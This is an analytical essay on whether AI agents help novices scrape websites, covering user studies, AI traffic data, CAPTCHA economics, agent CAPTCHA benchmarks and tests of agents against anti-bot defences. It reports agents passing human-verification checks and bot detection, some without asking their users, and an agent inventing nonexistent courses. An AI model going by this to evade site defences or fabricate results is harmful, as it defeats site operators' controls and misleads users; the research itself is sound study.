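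Researchers have often tested agents, but rarely with novices using them. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), for instance, compares agents with ordinary crawlers on 2,000 websites to help researchers choose and configure crawlers. The paid participants in the ScrapeBench experiment decided whether to scrape, but Imperial and colleagues note that they never scraped anything.

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) is the closest thing to a test with real novices. In the study, 31 people used two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. The participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent before. Each attempted two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development. They had 20 minutes per task and thought aloud as they worked, and the interviewer did not help with the tasks.

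Most participants did reasonably well, though the researchers had picked tasks they knew were feasible. Average usability ratings ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the agent and the task. But 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a site's bot check blocking the agent.

When these errors occurred, Operator usually froze without an error message, and many participants did not realise anything had gone wrong. One said afterwards, "I didn't realize it was failing." Others blamed an incompatible website, their own computer's security settings or themselves. A programmer whose script receives a block page can at least read the response and guess the cause. These users did not have to write a program, but they still had to diagnose failures, and they had no idea what to try next.

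Some failures produced a wrong answer instead of a frozen screen. Manus told one participant about courses that did not exist, even though it had searched the web. A person planning a holiday will probably check a flight before paying for it, but someone with a spreadsheet of 500 prices is much less likely to check every row. Invented values could therefore do more damage in scraping than in the tasks that Shome and colleagues set.

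Several participants also hesitated to trust the agents, and one did not want to share a Google login. That reluctance would limit what novices can extract from sites that require an account.

The study is limited as evidence about scraping because nobody tried to build a dataset, and nobody did the tasks by hand for comparison. Operator has also since become part of ChatGPT's agent, so its silent freezes may be gone. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) is more recent but is weaker evidence about novices. Its 20 participants were new to delegating work to agents, but the researchers admitted only people with enough technical ability to use OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands and change files on its user's computer. The need for this screening is a hint that some agents are still too technical for novices.

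No published experiment seems to have asked real beginners to collect a dataset from a protected site, so claims about novices on such sites rest on experts imitating them. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by building a mock shop with a known catalogue, adding one defence at a time, and giving some beginners an agent and others a point-and-click tool.

### Reading a page and getting it

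*AI web scraping and scalable data collection* (Jeđud, 2026) sets out the position of Zyte, a company that sells scraping services, that AI makes data easier to extract but "does not change access" to protected sites. A model can read a page without rules written for that site, and it often copes when the layout changes. Adding another site to a collection takes almost no extra work, since nobody has to write new rules. But a protected site can block the request before the model has anything to read.

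Jeđud also concedes that an AI model may return a plausible but wrong value where a broken extraction rule would often return a blank. The user then has to check the results against the site, which takes patience more than programming skill.

Reading pages this way is cheap. The median home page contains about 18 kilobytes of HTML, or very roughly 4,500 tokens. At the $1 to $4 per million input tokens that Jeđud quotes, reading 1,000 of these pages costs $4.50 to $18, plus a charge for the model's output. The hobbyist's 500 pages would cost $2.25 to $9, and the firm's 5 million would cost $22,500 to $90,000, on top of the $10,000 it already spends on fetching them. The firm therefore still has a reason to write rules for its biggest sites. Product pages may be longer than the median home page, though removing the parts that hold no data can shorten them.

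Zyte has a commercial interest in this argument because much of its business is getting pages from defended sites. Its account of how blocking works is still accurate for a model that reads pages other software has fetched, but it fits web agents less well, because an agent also operates the browser that makes the request. With a local agent, much of what the site checks is genuine, and a few agents got past every defence in Fayolle and colleagues' test. Shome and colleagues, by contrast, saw sites block a cloud agent, and its user could do nothing about it.

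Another Zyte article, *The anti-ban arms race* (Philar, 2026), complicates the claim. Philar explains that cheap addresses and simple tools were enough for most jobs in 2016. Anti-bot services now combine many signals into something like a credit score, and Zyte has 10 to 100 times as many possible approaches to choose from. On this account, gaining access has become more of a specialist's job, and a novice would have more reason to pay for it. But Philar adds that every team at Zyte now runs its own AI agents, and that the company is building tools to help them analyse sites' protections. So AI seems to change how specialists, at least, gain access. If it lowers their costs, novices could benefit through cheaper subscriptions without using an agent themselves.

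How much this matters depends on how many sites have defences against scraping. DataDome, which sells bot protection and so has an interest in finding sites exposed, sent ten kinds of automated test visitor to 21,491 popular websites. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3% of the sites let all ten through. Jeđud cites a separate survey from 2024 in which 33% of desktop sites ran a bot protection service, up from 29% two years earlier. In ScrapeBench, a similar share of sites, about 30%, blocked a simple script.

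Although these figures come from different samples and methods, they consistently indicate that roughly two-thirds of sites do little to stop a simple automated visitor. On those sites, the main technical obstacle was writing the scraper, and AI removes most of it. Sites might still respond to heavier scraping, but a hobbyist who slowly collects 500 pages may never trigger a response.

### Has scraping by non-experts grown?

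If AI has let many more people scrape, websites should be receiving more requests from them. Traffic has grown, but most of the growth comes from large companies. *FP-Agent* (2026) divides AI traffic into four kinds. Training crawlers gather text for building models, and search crawlers index pages for AI search engines. Assistants fetch pages to answer a user's question, and browsing agents operate a website on a user's behalf. Only assistants and browsing agents visit a page because an individual asked for something.

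Crawlers account for most of the measured AI traffic. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 websites, attributes 35% of visits to bots and classes 28% of those bot visits as AI-related, or about 10% of all visits. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports a similar share from the company 51Degrees, which found that visits by AI harvesting bots had risen more than 60% in a year.

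*terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging agents for access, cites Cloudflare's breakdown of AI crawling by purpose. Training accounted for 52% of requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025, and crawlers that serve several purposes made up more than 36%. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion AI requests between July and September 2026, 12.4 billion of them from two Meta crawlers. Growth on this scale reflects the decisions of a few companies that already had programmers, so it isn't evidence of what novices can extract.

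Fetches for a user's question are closer to the behaviour of ordinary people. In Known Agents' index, AI assistants account for 3.8% of bot visits, mostly from ChatGPT's fetcher. However, most people who ask a chatbot a question want an answer, not a dataset. The number of fetches also does not match the number of people. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) found that AI search systems reuse a fetched page across different users' accounts, so one fetch may serve many people. A single question can also set off several fetches.

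A website operator can separate the fetches an AI assistant makes for users from the company's other crawling. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) does this for one website, matching ChatGPT's fetches for users with its index crawls and with the human visitors it sent. Such a log records which page the assistant requested and when, but not whether the user wanted a quick fact or was collecting data for a spreadsheet.

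Browsing agents are the closest match to the novice in the earlier examples, but they are still rare. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) measured 9.8 million visitors over 30 days ending in late November. Agents made up 0.2% and other bots 44%. The sample comes from a two-month-old detection service with a few dozen customers, and Packer points out that sites with bot problems are more likely to sign up. However, a seller of agent detection would benefit from reporting a higher share of agents, which makes the low figure more believable.

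Microsoft's web analytics service, Clarity, has a much larger sample. It recorded 5.2 million sessions involving agents on 230,511 sites between August 13 and September 9, 2026, or less than one session per site per day on average (Rijo, 2026, *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans*). Clarity counted only agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the true number was somewhat higher.

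Traffic from AI agents is small but rising fast. *Agents act, LLMs recommend, People browse* (Naghdy, 2026) reports that Clarity's weekly agent sessions nearly doubled in three weeks to almost 2 million. In DataDome's data, requests from agent-driven browsers rose from 12.5 million in August to 58.2 million in September, which was about 0.7% of an average month's AI requests that quarter. A third of September's requests came from Muse, Meta's personal agent, which became fully available on September 22. Without Muse, the total still more than tripled.

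Such growth shows that people adopt agents quickly once a large company offers them one, but not that they use them to scrape. Microsoft Clarity's *What AI Agents Did on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026* (2026) describes agents exploring products and placing orders. Rijo reports that Clarity recorded a checkout event in 25% of agent sessions, compared with 15% of sessions by people alone, although Microsoft cannot tell the agent's clicks from the user's. According to Pogorelec, 8.9% of sampled Muse requests went to sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms, and most of those were forms. Much of this looks like shopping and filling in forms, but comparing prices can also involve reading dozens of product pages, which a shop would find hard to tell from a small scrape.

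None of these measurements identifies novices, because a website can sometimes recognise the software that visits it but not the skill of the person who started it. An experienced programmer and a beginner who give the same agent the same instruction produce much the same traffic. What little researchers know about users comes from other sources. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites evidence that people use Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations. People in these occupations include software developers and many others who have never written code.

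Packer's figure implies that novices' data-collecting agents made up at most roughly one visitor in 500, and that assumes every browsing agent in the sample was one of them. That is too few to change most sites' total traffic, though a site with an unusually valuable catalogue could receive far more than the average.

The limit does not cover scripts. When a beginner asks a chatbot for a scraper and runs it at home, its traffic looks like that of an ordinary Python program or, if the script drives a browser, resembles a person's. Pogorelec notes that controls aimed at named AI bots don't cover agents that use a regular browser, and a model-written script doesn't carry an AI company's name either. Such scripts were the method that worked quickly and cheaply on open pages in Bhardwaj and colleagues' benchmark, so traffic studies could well miss any large growth in novice scraping. AI companies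 are better placed to detect it, because their chat records show how many people ask for a scraper and whether they seem to understand the code they get back.

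## CAPTCHAs: from a hard problem for machines to a small fee

The skill barrier keeps out people who cannot program. The inventors of the CAPTCHA wanted to stop programmers too, with a test that no programmer yet knew how to make software pass.

### A test built on an unsolved problem

In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot asked its readers which graduate school in computer science was best. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own program. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) uses this poll to explain why websites need a way to tell people from programs. According to the paper, a site can mark its pages to ask search-engine bots to stay away, but the mark "only serves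 to say 'no bots, please'", and a site that wants a guarantee needs a CAPTCHA.

Nobody can prove that programs will always fail a CAPTCHA, because the human brain passes it, and von Ahn and colleagues, who invented the test, count the brain as a program. So they borrowed a method from cryptography. Cryptographers have no proof that factoring very large numbers is hard, but they build codes on that assumption because many capable people have tried and failed to find a fast way. CAPTCHAs rely on the same kind of assumption about an unsolved AI problem, such as reading distorted text.

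In their notation, a test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it meets two conditions:

- At least a share α of people pass it with a probability greater than β.
- Anyone with a program that passes it with a probability greater than η could use that program to solve an AI problem that researchers agree is hard.

The designer has to publish how the test works and may keep secret only the random choices used to generate each puzzle, so the test's security cannot depend on hiding its design.

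"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" describes a CAPTCHA as a win-win situation, because either nobody breaks it and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem by doing so.

The gap between people's and programs' success rates doesn't have to be large, because a site can repeat the test. Suppose people solve a puzzle 90% of the time and the best program solves it 10% of the time. If a visitor must solve at least four puzzles out of five, about 92% of people get through, but only about one program in 2,000. Repetition takes more of everyone's time, and it fails completely once programs do as well as people. Von Ahn and colleagues expected this to happen with any particular puzzle, and suggested that websites could then switch to a different one. They conceded that many AI researchers believed the field would eventually solve every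 such problem.

### People solved the puzzles for a tenth of a cent

This argument applies to programs that solve a CAPTCHA themselves, but a program that sends the puzzle to a paid human needs no advance in AI.

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied the trade in human answers by buying from eight services and posing as workers for two of them. They sent five of the services about 28,000 puzzles each over roughly four months. Prices ranged from $1 to $20 per 1,000 answers. Half of the answers arrived within 14 seconds and three-quarters within 20. At all but one service, 86% to 89% of the answers were correct.

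At those prices, 10,000 solved challenges cost between $10 and $200. At the cheapest rate, a customer who also paid for wrong answers would have spent about $11.50 to get 10,000 correct ones. Getting them one at a time would have taken 39 hours, but in the researchers' test the largest service answered 27 to 41 challenges a second, enough to finish 10,000 in four to six minutes.

Prices were low because wages were low and falling. In 2007 employers routinely offered workers as much as $10 per 1,000 puzzles. By 2010 a typical offer was 75 cents, and some workers earned 50 cents. One service owner, who recruited in China, India, Bangladesh and Vietnam, told the researchers that his workers averaged 10 to 12 seconds a puzzle. At 75 cents per 1,000, that comes to about 25 cents an hour.

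Software could not compete with paid human solvers in 2010. The service owner had tried automated solving and called it "a big waste of time". A specialised program that the researchers tested on one popular CAPTCHA got 18% to 30% right, compared with 75% to 90% for people. Websites could also change their puzzles as soon as they noticed a program. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a program costing $10,000 to write would have to solve 20 million puzzles before it became cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per 1,000.

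The win-win argument allowed for two outcomes, but the market had produced a third, in which automated visitors were getting through even though the AI problem remained unsolved.

Switching to a new puzzle did not help for long. In December 2009, one of Microsoft's sites began using a CAPTCHA that asked visitors to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs. Within six weeks, one service was selling answers for $4 per 1,000, twice its normal price. In the researchers' test, the service got 46.5% of the answers right, with a median time of 39 seconds.

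### A fee that a novice could pay

Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA is more an economic barrier than a technical one. It reduces an attacker's profit by the price of an answer. An earlier study had estimated that a spammer earned about $0.00001 per message. Motoyama's group calculated that, at that rate, an email account that cost a tenth of a cent in CAPTCHA fees paid for itself after 100 messages. If the email provider closed the account before then, the spammer lost money on it.

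The fee adds to a scraper's running cost r. If a site had shown a challenge on every page, the hobbyist from the earlier example would have paid between 50 cents and $10 for 500 pages at 2010 prices, or could have solved the puzzles by hand in about two hours. The firm would have paid between $5,000 and $100,000 for its 5 million pages, on top of the $10,000 it spent on fetching them. Few sites challenge visitors that often. With one challenge per 100 pages, the firm would have paid between $50 and $1,000.

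So a CAPTCHA by itself did very little to stop people with no skill and a little money. It could deter them only when the pages behind each challenge were worth less than a cent or two to them.

Novices did face some inconvenience. Customers needed software to send the puzzles to the services and use the answers, so those who couldn't program needed a ready-made tool. One such tool, which posted spam on forums, cost $540. Opening an account could also involve unusual checks. One service tried to keep out Western visitors by asking them to type the name of Russia's prime minister in Cyrillic, while another telephoned new customers only to ask whether they had opened an account.

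The service owner said he had thousands of customers, but that five to ten of them accounted for 75% of his traffic. This is one man's account of one business, and most of his customers were probably not scraping. But the cost model predicts this pattern of many small users and a few very large ones when getting past a barrier costs little per use.

### Machines overtook people

By 2014 machines could read the distorted text themselves. That year, Google researchers reported that their system for reading house numbers in Street View photographs could also read the hardest category of Google's own text CAPTCHAs with 99.8% accuracy. The win-win argument held here, because reading house numbers is useful for making maps, but websites that still relied on distorted text were worse off.

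In December 2014 Google replaced the text with a checkbox. It assessed the visitor's behaviour in the background and showed a picture puzzle only if it had doubts. In 2018 it released reCAPTCHA v3, which never interrupts the visitor and gives the website a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the visitor is to be human. The operator decides what to do about a low score.

Picture puzzles stayed in use. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) measured how well people solve them and other common types. The researchers recruited 1,400 people online, who solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs in total, and compared the results with the best bot results they could find in earlier papers.

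| Type of CAPTCHA | People, seconds | People, accuracy | Bots, seconds | Bots, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkbox (reCAPTCHA) | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| Picture puzzle (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| Picture puzzle (hCaptcha) | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Slider (Geetest) | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

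Searles and colleagues conclude that bots can solve all these types faster and more accurately than people. The table supports this less firmly than it seems to. The bots' scores come from different experiments, some on older versions of the puzzles. On reCAPTCHA's pictures, the bot's time falls within the human range. People's accuracy on the checkbox appears to be the share Google let through without a picture puzzle. The researchers had no answer key for distorted text, so they measured how often participants agreed with one another. Agreement rose to between 73% and 93% when they ignored capitalization.

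Still, people do not clearly outperform bots on any of these CAPTCHA types, so repeating the test makes matters worse. If people solve a picture puzzle 81% of the time and bots 85%, a site that requires two correct solutions in a row will admit 66% of the people and 72% of the bots.

### How web agents do

The bots in that comparison were special-purpose programs, and people still needed some skill or a supplier to use one. A web agent encounters a CAPTCHA while doing another task, and its user may not know there was one.

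In July 2025, the month OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent, a user posted screenshots of the agent ticking a box labelled "Verify you are human" while converting a video. Ars Technica reported that the agent's running commentary described the click as necessary to prove it was not a bot. The episode is weak evidence about CAPTCHA puzzles, because the agent never had to solve one. Cloudflare, which supplied the box, judges the visit in the background, much as Google does. The episode shows that one visit from a cloud agent passed those checks, but not how often that happened. In Shome and colleagues' user study, bot checks stopped some agents completely.

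Agents were still poor at puzzles in 2025. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), people solved 93.3% of the puzzles, while the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, solved 40%. Agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 25% each, and one running on GPT-4o solved 5.7%. The agents that nearly always failed the CAPTCHA pages in Bhardwaj and colleagues' benchmark date from the same period, and these scores are now outdated.

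Within a year, newer models had mastered some of the same kinds of puzzle. In early 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues reported in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle that required selecting a particular animal. On a harder type, where the visitor swaps two pictures to complete a row, leading models succeeded 80% to 90% of the time.

In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) built ten types of CAPTCHA and tested eight models on them in June. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the puzzles on clean pages, 79% on pages full of distracting content and 62% of the harder versions. The researchers then added a check on how the model solved each puzzle, such as whether its drag or click looked like a person's. On the eight types that had this check, Claude's success rate fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved only 45%.

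That advantage shrank quickly. In October, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 61% to 67% of similar tests that checked behaviour when using existing agent software, and 76% to 80% when using the researchers' own software. Both studies used simulated checks, which leave out much of the information commercial anti-bot services collect about visitors, so agents may do worse on real sites.

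Agents also remain erratic. In September 2026, Anthropic published a security report that included a CAPTCHA failure, which Capelouto (2026) covered in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes a fuller account. A Claude model powerful enough for Anthropic to restrict access to it had to pick the shape that didn't match the others, and it went back and forth over the same images until the challenge expired. In the same month, Sim's *AI Also Passes "Human Verification"* (2026), a Korean-language report for the Yonhap news agency, described an AI completing a 48-stage CAPTCHA-themed puzzle.

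Failing a CAPTCHA once matters less if the site allows another attempt. If the tries are independent, a model that passes 45% of the time has a 95% chance of passing at least once in five tries. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that a CAPTCHA has to keep the machine pass rate close to zero, and that even a 50% pass rate is a critical failure.

They designed 27 new types of puzzle to meet that standard. People solved 98.8% of them, in 31 seconds on average. The best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%, at a total cost of $3,122. Its score on every type was a multiple of 20%, which suggests that it attempted five puzzles of each type, or 135 in total. If so, it solved eight, at a cost of about $390 per solved puzzle.

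These numbers somewhat overstate how well the new puzzles stop models. The researchers kept a design only if people solved it more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter model, less than 30%, so they had already removed designs that were easy for models. Newer models have also since replaced the ones they tested. The puzzles don't stop paid human solvers either. A person takes about twice as long to solve one as the median answer took in 2010, so at the same wages the price might double, as it did for the cats and dogs, to between 0.2 and 4 cents.

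Newer research suggests that puzzles with a wide gap between people and programs are becoming harder to find. *GestaltBench* (November 2026) tested whether people and models can spot a picture hidden in an image. On one kind of image people led by 69% to 47%, but on another the best model beat them by 88% to 71%. Even the first gap is of little practical use, because a site that wanted to admit nine in ten people and refuse nine in ten programs would have to show every visitor more than 30 of these images, by a rough calculation using von Ahn and colleagues' method of repeating the test.

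Agents are an expensive way to solve CAPTCHAs for large-scale scraping. In Song, Peng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 used about 24,000 to 38,000 tokens and two to three minutes per attempt with the two most successful agent programs. At the $1 to $4 per million tokens that Jeđud quotes for reading web pages, each attempt would cost 2 to 15 cents, and probably more with a leading model. Human solvers charged 0.1 to 2 cents in 2010 and took 14 seconds. An agent is more convenient for a novice, who doesn't have to open an account with a solving service or connect a tool to it. A hobbyist who meets a dozen CAPTCHAs while collecting 500 pages would hardly notice the extra cost.

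### One signal among several

Companies that sell CAPTCHAs respond that they no longer rely on the puzzle alone. A correct answer is only one of the signals they use to score a visitor.

*Broken Gates* (2026) tested seven paid CAPTCHA-solving services in July. On CAPTCHAs that ask for a response, nearly all the services succeeded every time. On reCAPTCHA v3, which only gives a score, they reached a passing score 23% of the time on average. Three never reached one, and the best did so 63% of the time. A passing score is harder to buy than the answer to a puzzle because it depends on the whole visit.

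Combining defences also worked in 2010. Motoyama and colleagues report that Google asked new email users to solve a CAPTCHA, and also sent a code to their phones if something looked suspicious, such as several sign-ups from one address. They note, as an anecdote, that black-market Gmail accounts once cost $8 per 1,000 but became hard to find at any price. The CAPTCHA cheaply filtered out the least profitable abuse, and Google could reserve the more annoying phone check for a few visitors.

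A challenge can also produce useful information when an agent passes it. *CAPTA* (2026) uses the verification step to identify the language model behind an agent from the preferences shown in its choices. In one test, the researchers warned that a weather service might require verification, then sent 28 combinations of agents and models to use it. Every combination completed the check without asking its user. An operator could use the identification to treat agents differently depending on the model, but a new version of a model may have different preferences and be mistaken for a different model. The researchers also expect that some agents or users might refuse the check if they recognised it, and propose mixing it with ordinary CAPTCHAs to make it harder to recognise.

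For a novice, a scoring system is worse than a puzzle in one respect, because a user with a low score may see only an error page, with no explanation and nothing to solve. When an agent gets stuck on a picture of traffic lights, its user can often take over and solve it.

### What it costs everyone else

People who aren't scraping also have to pass these tests. Searles and colleagues found that participants who met CAPTCHAs in a realistic setting, while filling in a form to create an account, took 26.7% longer on average to solve them than those who had simply agreed to solve CAPTCHAs. Solving time also rose by about 0.09 seconds for each year of age, so a 70-year-old needs three to four seconds more than a 30-year-old.

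In a follow-up study, 174 of the 574 participants (30%) quit before the end, even though the researchers were paying them. Those creating accounts were more than twice as likely to quit as those who knew they had come to solve CAPTCHAs. Participants faced ten puzzles in a row, far more than most websites impose, so the 30% figure is not a fair estimate of how many customers a shop would lose. But a shop loses a sale each time someone gives up at the checkout, so operators have a strong reason to prefer background scoring.

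CAPTCHAs are much harder for some disabled people. Von Ahn and colleagues noted in 2003 that colour-blind people might fail tests that depend on telling colours apart. Blind visitors can't use picture puzzles and depend on an audio version, if the site has one. An earlier study cited by Searles and colleagues found that audio CAPTCHAs took 28.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 for distorted text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may burden disabled users disproportionately and that their own designs need further work on alternatives. Most of their 27 types are visual, and several depend on judging shadows, reflections or movement.

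The fee is also higher for ordinary visitors than for scrapers. If a visitor's time is worth $15 an hour, 14 seconds of it is worth about 6 cents. That is nearly three times the highest price the 2010 services charged per answer and nearly 60 times the lowest. At the same rate, each of the new 31-second puzzles would take up about 13 cents' worth of the visitor's time.

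## Detection by browser and network traits

An anti-bot service classifies visitors to a protected site by the traits of their connection and browser, so most of them never see a CAPTCHA. Getting past this check repeatedly used to take specialist knowledge, constant maintenance and money. A novice avoids most of this by using a web agent that runs in their own browser.

### How an anti-bot service reaches a verdict

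*Web Runner 2049* (Amin Azad, Starov and colleagues, 2020) examined 15 commercial anti-bot services, nearly all of which worked the same way. A website's operator adds the service's script to its pages. The script collects traits of each visitor's browser and device and sends them to the service, while the website reports what the visitor does, such as opening product pages or trying to log in. The service uses this information to calculate a risk score, which determines whether the visitor gets the page, a CAPTCHA, a limit on requests or a block.

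The visitor's network address is available first, followed by the traits of the connection and then those of the browser. Behaviour comes last because a visitor has to do something before anyone can judge it. Behaviour includes typing, scrolling, pointer movement, and how many pages the visitor opens and how fast.

Services also check whether the traits fit together. A program can identify itself as a phone's browser while its other traits belong to a desktop computer, a combination no real device would produce. Each service also learns from all its customers, so if it catches a bot on one shop's site, it can block the same bot on its first visit to another.

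The operator has to decide how high a score justifies a block, and every false alarm can lose a sale. If its traffic matched Packer's sample, a shop with 10,000 visitors a day would receive 5,580 people, 20 agents and 4,400 other bots. If its check wrongly blocks 1% of the people, it turns away 56 of them a day, nearly three for every agent it could stop. If 3% of those people would have spent $50 each, the shop loses $84 a day, or about $31,000 a year. Blocking the other bots may be worth that loss, but making the check stricter just to catch the agents probably isn't.

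Some of the services that Amin Azad and colleagues studied gave operators the raw score and let them choose the threshold. Others decided in the background, so an operator who noticed real customers being blocked had to contact customer support. Websites using the same service did not all block the same bots. The researchers suggest that some operators feared false alarms more than others, or had set the service up badly.

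### What detection stopped before language models

Amin Azad and colleagues tested how well the services worked against scraping. Six of the services had enough suitable customers for this test. For each of the six, they picked ten customer websites at random and tried to collect 1,000 pages from every site. They used eight automated tools, first from campus addresses and then from a public cloud. They also tested whether bots could break into accounts, using only accounts they had created themselves.

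More than 75% of the protected websites stopped the most basic bots, but browsers that people seldom automate got through on 75% to 80% of the scraping targets. Some sites blocked these browsers only after 300 to 600 pages, so a hobbyist who wanted 500 might have finished before being blocked.

IP addresses mattered less than the researchers had expected. One service let a simple script collect all 1,000 pages when it ran from a campus address, but stopped it after four pages when it ran from a cloud address. Four of the other five services treated campus and cloud addresses alike, although one of those four never blocked anything.

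PhantomJS, an early browser made for automation, performed worst in nearly every test. It did worse than plain scripts that could not run a page's JavaScript. The researchers' explanation is that so many attackers had used PhantomJS that services recognised it with confidence, whereas a visitor that ran no JavaScript might be a person who had turned it off.

If they are right, a scraping tool becomes less effective as more people use it. This is a particular problem for novices, who depend on free tools that thousands of others use. A professional can switch to a less common tool or maintain a private one that no service has encountered before.

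Maintenance took a lot of work even for experts. The researchers spent five person-months writing scripts for the websites they tested. They tested ten sites for each of ten services, so this was roughly one working day per site, although the scripts also had to handle logins. Some websites changed their anti-bot service before the tests were finished, and the researchers had to start again with new ones.

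Knowledge was only part of what a scraper needed to avoid detection. Someone had to know which traits gave a bot away, keep up as websites and services changed, and pay for IP addresses and for computers that could run full browsers. In the cost model, detection makes the skill cost k recur and raises the running cost r. A hobbyist who wants 500 pages would have to do almost as much upkeep as a firm that wants 5 million, which is nearly 10,000 times as much work per page.

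Novices could pay a scraping company to handle the upkeep. A recent test suggests that this usually works. In *Bot Detection*, Sarı used three commercial scraping services to retrieve content from more than 3,800 domains. The block rate was 6.7% on domains using Cloudflare, 16% on those using DataDome and 46.6% on those using Imperva. The average across all nine anti-bot companies compared, weighted by number of domains, was about 9%.

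Many Cloudflare customers use the company to speed up their websites or survive denial-of-service attacks and have never asked it to block scrapers, which partly explains its figure. Imperva's result shows that a specialised service can still stop professionals nearly half the time.

### Six agents and ten test sites

In early 2026, Fayolle and colleagues ran the most thorough published test of web agents against these defences. They built ten small websites, called honeysites, whose only purpose was to record visitors. One had no protection, seven had a single defence each, and two combined several defences, one using free and open-source tools and the other using Cloudflare's products.

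The researchers then sent 12 tools to the sites. Three were command-line programs that fetch raw pages, three were ordinary browser automation frameworks, and six were web agents. Between January 28 and February 24 they started 1,449 visits, of which agents made 1,079 and the researchers made 40 by hand for comparison. To succeed, an agent had to get past the defence, fill in a three-field form and submit it with an identifier that appeared only on the live page.

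The table shows how many tools got through. It counts each agent set-up separately, because the researchers tried several agents with different models, both in the cloud and locally, or with a stealth mode on.

| Defence | Command-line tools (of 3) | Browser automation (of 3) | Agent set-ups (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Refusing known bot names | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
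| Prosopo (open-source CAPTCHA) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Anubis (proof of work) | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Turnstile (Cloudflare's CAPTCHA alternative) | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Cloudflare's free bot blocking | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| Open-source combination | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Cloudflare combination | 0 | 0 | 10 |

None of the older tools passed either combination. OpenClaw passed every test, whether it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5. Claude for Chrome, an extension that Anthropic offers to paying subscribers, also passed every test when it ran on Sonnet 4.5. With Opus 4.5, it failed the Prosopo CAPTCHA and therefore the combination that included that CAPTCHA. All three set-ups that passed every test ran locally.

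The two defences that depend on a visitor's honesty stopped only Scrapy, which obeys robots.txt unless its user changes a setting. Proof of work stopped the command-line tools because they cannot run the calculation, but it did not stop any tool that had a browser.

Prosopo's CAPTCHA did best because an agent had to work out what to do and then click reliably. BrowserUse, an open-source agent, found the right spot but failed to click it. The researchers also counted it as a block when a Claude model declined to solve the CAPTCHA, so a few of the agents' failures do not reflect the strength of the defence.

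Agents that advertised a stealth mode often did worse against bot detection with it switched on. Crawl4AI, a crawling tool that uses a language model, passed reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile in its ordinary mode but failed both in stealth mode. BrowserUse's stealth mode failed reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's free bot blocking, which its ordinary cloud version passed. The stealth mode connected from data-centre IP addresses, and a reputation service had flagged 98% of its addresses for abuse, compared with 2% for the ordinary version.

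The Crawl4AI failures probably have a different cause. Its stealth mode alters some of the browser's traits but not others, which creates the mismatches that detection services look for. Stealth mode hurt more often than it helped in this test, although it passed Cloudflare's free bot blocking and the ordinary mode did not. A novice who switches on a feature labelled "stealth" has no way to tell whether it helps.

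### Recognising an agent and blocking it

Some agents passed every defence, but Fayolle and colleagues found that every agent left enough traces for a website to distinguish it from a person and from the other agents. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, on four-fifths of the recorded browser visits. They then used it to identify the tool behind each of the remaining visits, and averaged the results over ten runs.

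The classifier was right 59.6% of the time using the network address alone, 45.4% using connection traits alone, and 80.6% using both. Its accuracy was 93.1% with browser traits and 99.3% with all the evidence combined. Connection traits were enough to identify ChatGPT's agent every time. Agents running on the same computer shared an address and often the same browser software, so they were hard to tell apart without the browser traits.

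The 99.3% figure is weak evidence about false alarms. All 40 human visits came from the researchers' own two computers, and only about eight of them would have been in each test. Even if the classifier had recognised all 40 as human, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7%. At that rate, the shop in the example would turn away 391 people a day.

*FP-Agent*, published a month earlier, compared seven agents with a more varied group of people. Fifty-six students used their own computers to book a flight, shop and post on a forum, all on a test website. Each agent performed 1,000 trials of the same kinds of task. The study reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a classifier misses members of a group or puts the wrong visitors in it.

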